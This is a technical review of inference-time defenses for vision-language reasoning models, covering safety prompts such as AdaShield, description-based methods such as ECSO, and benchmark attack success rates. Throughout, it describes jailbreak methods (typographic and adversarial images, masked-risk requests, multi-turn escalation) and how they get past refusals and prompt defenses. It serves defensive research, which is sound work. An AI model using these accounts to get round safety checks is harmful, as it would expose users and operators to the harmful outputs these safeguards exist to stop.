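# Inference-time safeguards for vision-language reasoning models

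## What are inference-time safeguards, and why do vision-language reasoning models need them?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A vision-language reasoning model is also trained to write out its intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests too, but people keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals.

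An inference-time safeguard is a defense that acts while a model is in use, without changing the weights of the model it protects, called the target model. It can be as simple as a paragraph of instructions or as complex as a second model that checks every input and output. Vision-language models need safeguards more than text-only models do, because refusals learned on text transfer poorly to images. Training a model to reason has often made it less safe.

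### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose someone photographs the bottles under a kitchen sink and asks which of them is safe on a marble worktop. A vision encoder turns the photograph into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a connector projects those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a fixed vector for each. It then processes the photograph and question together and predicts its output one token at a time, as Ding, Li and Zhang explain in *ETA* (2024).

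A reasoning model writes the trace first. Here it might note that the labels show a limescale remover, a bleach spray and a dish soap, that limescale remover is acidic, and that acid etches marble. Then comes the answer: use the dish soap. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, write this as a probability. With x for the image and question together, z₁ to zₙ for the steps of the trace, y for the answer and π for the model:

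p(y, z | x) = π(z₁ | x) · π(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · π(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁) · π(y | x, z)

Because each step depends on all the steps before it, a misread label in z₁ can carry through to the answer, and so can an early correction.

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this end-to-end design with pipelines in which one model describes the image and a text-only model reasons from the description. These pipelines lose visual detail and accumulate errors. In one family of safeguards, the same loss of detail is a deliberate trade-off.

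A safeguard can step in at four points on the route:

- **Before the model.** A guard model, which is a separate model that labels content safe or unsafe, can inspect the photograph and the question. Alternatively, a helper can swap the photograph for a written description.
- **In the prompt.** The operator can add a safety system prompt, a standing instruction to check for harm and refuse where needed.
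- **During the reasoning.** A monitor can score each step of the trace and push the model back on course when a step looks dangerous.
- **On the output.** A guard model can screen the draft answer, or the target model can judge its own draft, which is a self-check.

Any of these safeguards could also interfere with a harmless request. For example, an overly sensitive one will block a question about a worktop because the photo shows bleach and acid together. This is called over-refusal, and a safeguard that reduces harm by refusing every request is useless.

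### Why images weaken refusals

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from that year, with requests about illegal activity. The model gave harmful answers to 5.25% of the requests when they were written as plain text, and to 77.32% when the key phrase was moved into an image that combined a picture with writing.

The usual explanation is that refusal training covered only the vectors for text tokens, which can take a limited number of values because the vocabulary is finite. Image vectors are continuous and can land anywhere, often far from any text vector. Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each image vector with the nearest text vector, and the rate of unsafe answers fell by 7%. The result modestly supports the explanation, but the replacement also discards much of the image's content, so some of the drop may come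 from the model having less information about the image.

According to *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), adding an image shifts the model's internal representations away from the region where it learned to refuse. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger gap between image and text vectors are more likely to answer harmful prompts. Ding and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a language model to use images weakens its refusals even when no image is present.

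Researchers disagree about why images make these models easier to jailbreak. Some think the image stops the model from recognizing harm. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model recognizes the harm but fails to refuse. Even a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's jailbreak rate on one test by 28.13%. Jailbroken responses often included a safety warning, and in three older models the internal vectors for harmless, refused and jailbroken requests formed separate clusters. Their defense takes the direction from the average refused request to the average jailbroken one, measures how far the image has moved the current request's vector along it, and subtracts that shift. This requires access to the model's internals.

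The dispute matters for safeguards because a reminder or self-check can help only if the target model still detects the harm. Otherwise, the help has to come from outside the model. Wei and colleagues based their case mainly on requests whose text is openly harmful, so it is weaker for requests whose text looks innocent.

Newer models also score lower for safety when tests include images. In *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the best group of models scored above 0.77 on text tests, while the best group on image-and-text tests, which included GPT-5.2, scored between 0.65 and 0.71. Every tier of models showed a drop, although the comparison is loose because the tests differ.

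Reasoning training can weaken safety further, an effect Fang and colleagues named the reasoning tax. Ghosal and colleagues measured attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield harmful output, on a set of image-based jailbreaks called HADES. The rate was 69.07% for R1-Onevision, a 2025 reasoning model, and 19.13% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL. In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated 11 reasoning models and found that jailbreak success was about 11.5 percentage points higher on average than for the base models. On tests of whether a model notices a risk by itself, safety fell less and sometimes improved.

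How much safety a model loses when it reasons varies widely. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning and found that harmful answers rose from 14.68% to 43.70% for Llama-3.2V-11B, but only from 11.31% to 15.34% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B and from 12.80% to 13.96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the *DeepSight* tests, reasoning models were slightly safer on average (0.563 against 0.538), though those averages cover different models rather than matched pairs.

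### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that defenses are often specific to one class of attack and may not generalize. A figure for how well a defense works therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attack exploited. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort threats by whether they work through one modality, a mismatch between modalities, or the combination of modalities. They add that a defender cannot assume in advance which modality carries the harm.

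A *typographic attack* puts the harmful request into the image as written words. The model can read the request but often doesn't refuse it, even when it would refuse the same request typed as text.

A *generated-image attack* keeps the typed text vague and shows the harmful topic in an AI-generated image. In 2023, this did little by itself against LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across all of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, the average attack success rate was 41.01% with plain text, 45.37% with generated images, and 71.52% with typographic images.

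An *adversarial image* looks ordinary to a person, but an attacker has computed small changes to its pixels that distort the vision encoder's output. Because the attack exploits a weakness in the encoder, a filter that looks for visible harm may miss it.

*Masked risk* covers requests whose text looks innocent and whose danger lies in the image or in the combination. For example, a neutral question about "this equipment" changes meaning when the photograph shows drugs and syringes. Shi and colleagues grade requests by how well the text and the image each hide the intent. In the hardest grade, both are harmless on their own. Heavy disguise also hindered the attacker, because the models often failed to recognize the intended request. With fully innocent text, the share of relevant answers fell from 93% to 50.8% as the image became more neutral.

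Some attacks target the model's reasoning trace. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) lists four types of attack on reasoning models: attacks on reasoning length, attacks on answer correctness, prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input) and jailbreaks. Jailbreaks matter most here. Lou and colleagues describe how attackers use exposed intermediate steps to get around a model's refusals.

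### Benchmarks and scores

Six test sets recur in this field.

- MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 image-text pairs in 13 scenarios, with typographic, generated and combined images.
- FigStep consists of 500 harmful requests on 10 topics, all in typographic form.
- HADES has roughly 700 items in five categories and hides or amplifies harmful intent in crafted images.
- JailbreakV-28K pairs jailbreak texts with varied images, to see whether attacks on text-only models carry over.
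- VLSBench, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, has 2,241 pairs with harmless text, which makes it the main test of masked risk.
- VLSafe has 1,110 malicious pairs in its test split, and as *RapGuard* (2024) notes, the typed text states the intent openly, so a model can pass without understanding the image.

The main score is the attack success rate. If 30 of 200 harmful requests yield harmful output, the rate is 15%, and the defense success rate is the remaining 85%. The score depends heavily on the counting rule. Ghosal and colleagues sample three responses per request and count a success if any one of them is harmful. Under that rule, a model that fails 15% of the time on every request, independently each time, scores 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, compared with 15% if only one response is sampled.

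They also count harm in both the trace and the answer. A base model writes no trace, so some of R1-Onevision's 50-point gap could come from harmful content that appears only in its trace. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because when Fang and colleagues judged answers alone, their reasoning models still had an attack success rate 25.89 points above that of the base models.

Researchers usually evaluate guard models by F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful items the guard flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a guard flags 120 requests, 80 of them correctly. Recall is 80/100, or 0.80, and precision is 80/120, or about 0.67. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 0.73. If every flagged request is blocked, the guard also blocks 40 of the 900 harmless requests.

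F1 depends on the share of test requests that are harmful. If the same guard screens 1,000 requests and only 10 are harmful, at the same error rates it catches 8 of them and raises about 44 false alarms. Its F1 drops to roughly 0.26. Real traffic may well look more like this than like a benchmark.

### What "without retraining" means

A "training-free" safeguard leaves the target model's weights fixed, but its other parts may have needed considerable training or tuning. Ding and colleagues present ETA as needing no additional training, but it relies on a reward model trained on human preferences and on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Ghosal and colleagues also leave the target model unchanged, but they score its reasoning steps with Llama Guard 3, a separately trained guard model. They used 500 held-out benchmark examples to choose the phrase with which they correct the target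 model.

Ding and colleagues give three reasons not to simply retrain the target model: fine-tuning for safety takes a lot of data and labor, can damage general abilities, and often generalizes poorly to attacks outside the training set. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* also cites over-refusal as a drawback.

These complaints are fair, but retraining can work well. Lou and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Onevision on examples of safety-minded reasoning and cut its attack success rate from 72.20% to 15.80% on FigStep and from 79.57% to 21.79% on MM-SafetyBench. The better argument for external safeguards is that operators can use them when retraining is impossible or too slow. A business that rents a model through someone else's interface usually cannot change the weights, and even a developer who can may want protection against a new attack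 before the next training run. In the meantime, an operator can change an instruction or swap a guard model. However, many of these safeguards add work to every request, including harmless ones.

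## How much protection does a safety instruction in the prompt give?

A safety instruction can give a lot of protection for very little work. On attacks that put the harmful content in a picture, adding one paragraph to the prompt cut the attack success rate against several older models by more than half, and sometimes to zero. The effect varies widely between models and shrinks when an attack differs from those the defenders anticipated.

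Much of the evidence concerns the method in *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Its static version uses one fixed instruction, and its adaptive version picks an instruction to suit each request. Both target typographic and generated-image attacks but don't cover adversarial images.

### One fixed instruction

The static version adds the same handwritten paragraph of instructions to every request. Under these instructions, the model should examine the image for harmful text or objects, consider the image and the request together, and answer "I am sorry" if the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous. Otherwise, it should carry out the request.

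Wang and colleagues rewrote or removed parts of the safety instruction and found that the fixed reply for the model to use mattered most. CogVLM, an open model from 2023, had an attack success rate of 85.19% on FigStep with no defense and 0% with the full instruction. When the instruction was only to refrain from engaging with harmful content, with no fixed reply, the rate was 80.77%.

Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak if it contained none of the phrases from a list of typical refusals, so telling a model to say "I am sorry" improves its score even if it then helps anyway. For the main results, they also had a GPT model recheck the answers, but for the wording tests they reported only the phrase-based score.

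Mentioning the image also helped. A shorter instruction to check only whether the request was harmful left CogVLM at 51.99% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 16.07% for the full paragraph. The closing sentence, which tells the model to carry out safe requests, helps preserve performance on ordinary tasks. Without it, CogVLM's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills marked out of 100, fell from 45.9 to 14.3.

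No wording worked best for every model and test. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a version that only asked the model to check the image let through 0.23% of FigStep attacks, compared with 26.05% for the full paragraph. Averaged over both models and both tests, however, the full paragraph let through fewer attacks, about 17% compared with 22% for the image-check version.

### An instruction for each request

The static version did poorly on topics such as legal, financial and health advice. A general warning about danger doesn't specify that the operator wants the model to avoid giving financial advice. The adaptive version therefore uses a second language model, Vicuna-v1.5-13B, and a small set of malicious examples (156 from MM-SafetyBench and 50 from FigStep) to prepare more specific instructions in advance.

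1. The target model receives a malicious example together with the static instruction. If it refuses, the instruction goes straight to step 4.
2. If the target model complies, the second model reads the failed instruction and the harmful answer. It then writes a new instruction and gives a reason for the change. It also has the safety rule for that topic to work from.
3. The target model tries again with the new instruction, and the loop repeats until it refuses.
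4. The defenders try the instruction on a separate validation set and drop it if 80% or more of the attacks still succeed. GPT-4 rewords the survivors for variety, and the rewordings that work join a pool.

The 80% limit is very lenient. Wang and colleagues found that stricter limits made the defense weaker, probably because they left fewer instructions to choose from.

The pool stores each instruction with the malicious example that produced it. When a new request arrives, CLIP turns its text and image into vectors, and the system joins them end to end. The system then compares the combined vector with every stored example by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. If the closest example scores above 0.7, the system adds its instruction to the prompt. Otherwise, it treats the request as harmless and adds nothing.

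If the text and image vectors each have length 1, the score is a plain average:

similarity = ½ × (text similarity + image similarity)

Suppose a request has a text similarity of 0.9 to a stored attack. With an image similarity of 0.6, it scores 0.75 and gets a safety instruction, but with 0.4 it scores 0.65 and gets none. FigStep's requests all share the same typed text, so a new FigStep item has a text similarity of 1 and needs only an image similarity above 0.4 to get one. An attack with unfamiliar text and an unfamiliar picture could go through with no protection. Raising the threshold improved MM-Vet scores but let more attacks succeed.

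### Early results

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on three open models in March 2024. The figures below are attack success rates in percent, measured with the phrase list; those from the GPT recheck are in brackets.

| Model and test | No defense | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM, FigStep | 85.19 (62.74) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| CogVLM, MM-SafetyBench | 83.62 (71.80) | 16.07 (9.11) | 1.37 (1.43) |
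| LLaVA-1.5-13B, FigStep | 70.47 (87.21) | 26.05 (35.58) | 10.47 (22.33) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, MM-SafetyBench | 75.75 (67.71) | 24.43 (20.61) | 15.22 (15.43) |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B, FigStep | 95.71 (3.33) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B, MM-SafetyBench | 65.75 (23.92) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

The recheck confirms a large effect for CogVLM and LLaVA, though LLaVA looks worse on FigStep by that measure. The phrase-based score can miss harm because its phrase list, which Wang and colleagues print in *Appendix For AdaShield*, includes words like "avoid" that can easily appear in a harmful answer.

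The MiniGPT-v2 result on FigStep is weak evidence that the static instruction protects the model. The undefended model almost never refused, but the recheck found harm in only 3.33% of its answers, so there was little for the defense to prevent. The instruction also cut the model's MM-Vet score from 14.8 to 1.4, and a model that has nearly stopped giving useful answers will have a low attack success rate anyway.

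Wang and colleagues also tested instructions drawn from the pool at random, which shows how much the matching adds. On MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA's rate was 24.43% with the static instruction, 18.20% with a random one from the pool and 15.22% with the best match, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from having refined instructions and one-third from choosing the best match. On FigStep, matching added even less, lowering the rate from 11.67% with a random instruction to 10.47%.

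### A second team's test

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on six open models from 2023 and early 2024, using 200 harmful requests delivered through three kinds of image attack. A classifier trained to recognize harmful answers scored the responses, which avoids the problem with apologies.

Averaged over the six models, the attack success rate on FigStep fell from 25.1% to 3.1% with the static version and 0.9% with the adaptive one. On MM-SafetyBench it fell from 22.2% to 3.5% and 2.0%, and on HADES from 26.4% to 7.2% and 2.8%. These results support the original claim well for these models and attacks.

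The starting rates depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-4 scored the same undefended FigStep answers, the average was 51.7%. Weng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 counts a description of a harmful image as harm, while the classifier checks for an answer to the request.

The averages also hide one case where the instruction backfired. The static version raised Qwen-VL's rate on HADES from 11% to 16%, while the adaptive version lowered it to 0.6%. An operator who added the static version without testing it would have unknowingly made the model less safe.

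Weng and colleagues conclude that the adaptive version does little harm to a model's usefulness and may improve it. That holds for five of their six models, but the MM-Vet score of the sixth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell by half, from 30.6 to 15.2 out of 100. Wang and colleagues had found almost no loss for the 13B version of the same model (36.8 to 36.3). MM-Vet was not built to measure over-refusal, which is a separate problem.

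### Before or after the request?

Accounts differ on where AdaShield puts its instruction. Wang and colleagues write that it goes before the user's text, but their directions to the second model place it after. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) places it at the end of the prompt, while *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) places it at the start.

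The order makes some difference. In October 2025, Zhong, Fok and Thing compared the two orders on three open models in *Enhanced MLLM Black-Box Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. They used HADES and a stronger attack of their own, and a separate model judged harm. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model and attack | No defense | Static, after | Static, before | Adaptive, after | Adaptive, before |
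|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, HADES | 60.53 | 8.20 | 5.51 | 2.60 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, stronger | 84.26 | 18.07 | 11.06 | 10.58 | 8.58 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B, HADES | 50.33 | 37.29 | 34.07 | 30.36 | 28.11 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B, stronger | 69.97 | 40.36 | 39.44 | 35.89 | 34.80 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small, HADES | 28.18 | 22.82 | 14.16 | 19.64 | 11.07 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small, stronger | 77.60 | 38.13 | 34.38 | 31.17 | 29.20 |

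Putting the instruction first lowered the attack success rate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.92 to 8.66 percentage points and by 3.7 on average. The improvement is modest, but it only requires reordering the prompt. The choice of model matters far more. With the static instruction first, HADES succeeded 5.51% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and 34.07% on MiniGPT-4.

Zhong and colleagues chose this order because earlier work suggested that models give more weight to text near the start of the prompt. They did not measure this effect in their own models, and there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the static result. In the version Wang and colleagues print, the static paragraph ends by telling the model to carry out the *following* instructions, but no instructions follow when the paragraph comes after the user's request.

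Zhong and colleagues also didn't test the reordered prompts on harmless requests, which a model may refuse more often if it pays more attention to the warning. Both orders put the warning in the same block of text as the request, so the result is weak evidence about models that keep the operator's instructions in a separate field.

### Conversations with several turns

All these tests used single requests. In a conversation, a user can reveal a harmful aim gradually, or state it at the start and then ask innocent-sounding questions. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests both patterns with 752 photographs and 12,032 three-turn dialogues.

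In the *escalation* dialogues, the first two questions are harmless, but the third points to a harmful aim when read with them and the scene. In the *context-switch* dialogues, the user states the harmful aim first. Every unsafe dialogue has a safe twin with the same scene and most of the same wording. For example, with a photograph of people near a cliff edge, an escalation dialogue may end with a question about where the rock could give way, while its safe twin ends with one about safety equipment for hikers. A model that refuses whenever the image shows a cliff will do badly on the safe twins.

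GPT-5-mini scored answers to the unsafe dialogues for safety and answers to the safe ones for helpfulness, both from 1 to 5. The models also took a four-option multiple-choice test on what the user was trying to do.

Liu, Kim and colleagues added safety prompts to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a much newer model than those in the AdaShield tests. They tried Defensive Prompt Patch, a safety prompt designed for language models in general, and the adaptive version of AdaShield. The scores combine dialogues that include the image with text-only versions that replace the image with a description.

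| Score | No defense | AdaShield, adaptive | Defensive Prompt Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, escalation | 2.42 | 3.49 | 3.74 |
| Safety, context switch | 2.87 | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Helpfulness, escalation | 3.59 | 3.49 | 3.57 |
| Helpfulness, context switch | 3.65 | 3.64 | 3.84 |
| Intent recognized, unsafe escalation | 49.04% | 45.85% | 51.63% |
| Intent recognized, unsafe context switch | 76.20% | 51.30% | 54.02% |

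A few lines of text raised safety by more than a point on a five-point scale and left helpfulness almost unchanged. This is a strong result, and the largest safety gain among the five defenses in the study. In the escalation dialogues, this small open model scored higher with either prompt than GPT-5.2 did with no added defense (3.40), but lower than Claude Opus 4.5 (4.32). The text-only prompt also beat AdaShield on all four safety and helpfulness scores, so instructions designed around images had no clear advantage here.

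A prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning improved safety much less. It raised the escalation safety score only to 2.54 and cut helpfulness to 2.71. In the context-switch dialogues, it slightly lowered safety. A safety prompt seems to help because it tells the model what to look for and do, which general encouragement to think does not.

On unsafe context-switch dialogues, both safety prompts lowered the model's intent recognition by more than 20 points, even though its answers became safer. Liu, Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model became more cautious without understanding the user better. Because the model was told to refuse dangerous content, it may also have sometimes refused to answer the multiple-choice question, which would count as a wrong answer. Under either explanation, safer answers are not good evidence that the model has understood the user's intent.

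Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct does not write a reasoning trace before it answers, so these gains may not carry over to reasoning models, for which AdaShield has separate results.

### Why a safety instruction fails

A safety instruction makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the model predicts its answer from the whole prompt, including the user's image and question. A jailbreak makes a refusal less likely. Which has the larger effect depends on the model and on the wording of both.

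An attacker can also keep changing x, while the operator normally fixes s in advance. If a model has a 95% chance of refusing each of ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The large effect of the fixed "I am sorry" reply fits Wei and colleagues' view that models often recognize harm but fail to refuse. An instruction should help less when the model has nothing suspicious to notice, as with adversarial images and the hardest masked-risk requests. Weng and colleagues left AdaShield out of their adversarial-image tests because it was not designed for such images. Some later defenses put the safety phrase inside the reasoning trace, after the model has begun to interpret the request.

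Another problem is that an instruction tuned on known attacks may not work as well against others. Wang and colleagues tested this by refining instructions on some topics and attacking the model on others. When they refined instructions only on easier topics, such as fraud and hate speech, attacks on harder topics, such as legal and financial advice, succeeded 27.38% of the time, compared with 16.82% when they used examples from all topics. Instructions refined on the harder topics worked well on the easier ones, where attacks succeeded 10.95% of the time. However, all the attacks came from MM-SafetyBench, so only the topics were new.

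The instructions lost more of their benefit when moved to another model. LLaVA-1.5-13B's rate on FigStep was 10.47% with instructions refined on LLaVA itself, 25.43% with instructions refined on CogVLM, and 26.05% with the plain static paragraph. LLaVA therefore lost nearly all the benefit of refinement, although Wang and colleagues count this as successful transfer. An operator who switches to a new model will probably need to refine the pool again.

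Safety instructions did even worse against a kind of attack they weren't tuned on. Zhong and colleagues refined their instructions on MM-SafetyBench examples and then tested them on HADES. On MiniGPT-4-7B, 30.36% of attacks succeeded with the adaptive version of the instructions in its original position. Weng and colleagues had reported 3.4% for the same model, the same defense and a version of the same attack. The two teams used different judges and somewhat different forms of HADES, so the mismatch between the tuning examples and the test attacks can't explain the whole gap. Still, an operator who relied on the lower figure could have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of about nine.

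Zhong and colleagues' stronger attack then raised the rate on all three models, roughly quadrupling it on LLaVA-1.6, from 2.60% to 10.58%. They had not tuned that attack to the wording of the safety instruction, which a determined attacker could try to do.

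## Does replacing the image with a description make the model safer?

Some safeguards replace the harmful image with a written description, so that the model receives the request as text, where it has learned to refuse harmful requests. On a widely used open model from 2023, this cut the share of typographic attacks that produced harmful answers from about half to a tenth. It works only if the description includes what makes the image harmful and the model would refuse the same request in text. Two newer models were much less safe when answering from a description alone than when answering from the image.

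### How ECSO works

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a four-step method called ECSO.

1. The target model drafts an answer to the image and question as usual.
2. The same model reads the question and its draft, and answers yes or no to whether the draft is harmful. If it answers no, the user gets the draft.
3. If it answers yes, the model describes the image with the user's question in view, so that the description covers what the question needs.
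4. The model answers the question again from the description, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical. The user sees only this second answer.

Suppose an image shows a phrase about hacking into a bank account, and the user types a question about how to do what the phrase describes. LLaVA-1.5-7B drafts an answer, flags its own draft as harmful, and writes a description of the image that includes the phrase. The harmful request is now in plain text, and the model refuses it.

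The target model does all of this itself, so the operator doesn't need a second model, but a flagged request takes four calls instead of one.

### The evidence behind the design

ECSO relies on the claims that these models would refuse harmful requests if the image were removed and that they can recognize harm in their own answers.

Gou and colleagues tested the claim about refusals on VLSafe, which pairs openly harmful requests with harmless images that aren't needed to answer them. With the image included, four of five open models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, while the fifth, Qwen-VL-Chat, did so more often. All five came close to 100% when the image was removed.

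This is strong evidence that even an irrelevant image was suppressing refusals the models had already learned. It is also the easiest case for removing images, because the requests didn't depend on them. Newer models have largely lost this weakness. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) found that a plainly harmful request rarely succeeded on most of five newer models, with or without an unrelated harmless image.

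To test whether models can recognize harmful answers, Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers written by LLaVA-1.5-7B, half safe and half unsafe. GPT-4 labeled the answers and people double-checked the labels. Five models then classified each answer as safe or unsafe. ShareGPT4V-7B was right 96.6% of the time and LLaVA 95.0%, while the other three scored between 86.9% and 92.7%. Removing the image made little difference to their accuracy.

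That test was easier than real use because the safe answers all came from ordinary image questions and the unsafe ones from attack benchmarks. A model could score well just by telling harmless topics from harmful ones. All five models judged LLaVA's answers, so only LLaVA was judging its own.

The test supports checking the draft answer rather than the request. LLaVA's accuracy was 75.6% when it judged the image and question, 82.6% when it judged a description and the question, and 95.0% when it judged the draft. Gou and colleagues attribute this to harm being more explicit in an answer than in a question or picture.

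### Results on attacks

The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4 judged the answers and people verified its judgments. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers, so higher is safer.

| Image type | No defense | ECSO | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 85.0 | 95.4 | 10.4 |
| Images of text | 48.1 | 90.3 | 42.2 |
| Picture and text combined | 48.8 | 86.4 | 37.6 |

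This report recomputes the averages without the defense for images of text and for combined images. Gou and colleagues give 31.7% and 32.1%, but the figures in their columns average 48.1% and 48.8%, which also fit the gains they report.

The other four models improved too. On combined images, the share of their answers that were harmless rose from 44–54% to 79–85%. On VLSafe, LLaVA gained 71.3 points and reached 91.8%.

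These MM-SafetyBench averages cover only eight of the benchmark's 13 scenarios. Gou and colleagues left out political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice because the models did badly on them even without images. When they ran ECSO on those five scenarios, the share of LLaVA's answers to combined images that were harmless went from 2.2% to 2.5%. Averaged over all 13 scenarios, the gain is about 23 points instead of 37.6.

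Leaving these scenarios out of the main table was reasonable because they show a limit of the idea rather than a fault in the procedure. LLaVA gave acceptable answers to the same requests in plain text only 10.5% of the time, so removing the image could restore very few refusals. ECSO would do little to help an operator stop a model from giving financial advice. One model, InternLM-XComposer, did improve on these scenarios, but only from 10.7% to 25.0%.

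### Is it really the missing image?

ECSO scored 90.3% on images of text, while LLaVA scored 81.9% on the same requests typed as plain text. If ECSO only turned the model back into a text-only one, it shouldn't beat the text-only score. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the words "harmless and ethical" in the last step, which amount to a safety instruction.

Gou and colleagues also tested letting the model keep the image alongside the description for its second answer. This lowered the share of harmless answers on VLSafe from 91.8% to 85.6%. The drop was larger on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image. They conclude that removing the image is the key to the method.

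The VLSafe figures are weak evidence that removing the image makes the model safer. Removing it accounts for only about 6 of the 71 points gained, so the rest must come from other parts of the procedure, such as the description or the safety wording. When Gou and colleagues added only the safety wording to ordinary prompts, it helped but left the models vulnerable.

A later experiment also suggests that the second answer matters more than the description. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested ECSO against harmful requests in disguised text on five commercial models: three versions of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With no image attached, ECSO had almost no effect. For instance, one kind of attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO.

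When Zhang and colleagues attached an image to the same requests, the rate under ECSO fell to 10% with an irrelevant image and 14% with a blank white one. Without ECSO, the added images barely changed the rate. A description of a blank image contains nothing useful, so the protection can't have come from better information about the picture.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that ECSO runs its second pass only when the request includes an image. If so, operators can't rely on it for text-only requests. Attaching a blank image to every request isn't a good fix, because adding an image made the models refuse far more harmless requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals of these requests rose from 11% to 78% when an irrelevant image was attached, whether or not ECSO was running.

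### False alarms

Gou and colleagues measured how often the self-check flagged harmless questions on three tests of general visual ability. Across five models, the rate ranged from zero to 4.6%, and for LLaVA it never exceeded 1.3%. A false alarm also does less harm here than in a system that blocks requests, because the user still gets an answer based on the description. LLaVA's score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 64.6 to 64.2.

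The question-aware description helps a little with these cases. When ShareGPT4V-7B wrote a general caption instead, its MMBench score fell from 66.1 to 65.8. In one example, the question was about where two elephants stood. The question-aware description gave their positions, but the general caption left them out and the model answered wrongly. Gou and colleagues measured only usefulness in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a general caption would be less safe.

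These general tests provide little evidence about over-refusal on sensitive subjects. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate check with 100 harmless requests. On text alone, ECSO changed refusal rates by no more than two points. With an irrelevant image attached, the change ranged from a six-point drop to a seven-point rise. ECSO seems to add little over-refusal.

### Giving the description to a separate judge

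ECSO checks for harm after the target model has drafted an answer. LLM-Pipeline, a method from *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), checks the request first. A separate text-only model reads the user's question, with or without a description of the image, and either rejects the request or passes it on. The target model answers accepted requests from the original image, so it keeps all the visual detail.

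Guo and colleagues tested four text-only judges. On VLSafe, where the harmful intent is clear from the question, the judges did well without a description of the image. Llama 3.1 8B let through 0.7% of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 70B 6.2%, Mistral-7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5-14B 22.3%.

MM-SafetyBench is harder, because the harm is mostly in the image. Guo and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B to write the image descriptions for the judges. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each judge let through, so lower is safer.

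| Judge | Images of text, question only | Images of text, with description | Combined images, question only | Combined images, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 66.9 | 49.7 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.3 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 38.3 | 80.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.6 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 79.6 |

The description helped Llama 3.1 8B a great deal and the larger Llama 3.1 70B hardly at all. Even in the best result, more than a third of the attacks got past the judge. The share that would have caused harm may be smaller, since the target model can still refuse a request that the judge accepts. The benchmark also includes the advice and politics scenarios, which text-only models tend to answer.

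Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison on VLGuard, a set that pairs safe and harmful images with questions, and repeated both tests with a hint about the kind of harm to look for. Across all 32 before-and-after comparisons, the description lowered the rate in 16 and raised it in 16.

Half of those increases came from Qwen2.5, and Guo and colleagues found that it often declined harmful requests in words their list of refusal phrases didn't include. Without Qwen2.5, the description helped in 16 of 24 comparisons, which is still a mixed record for a step meant to supply the missing information.

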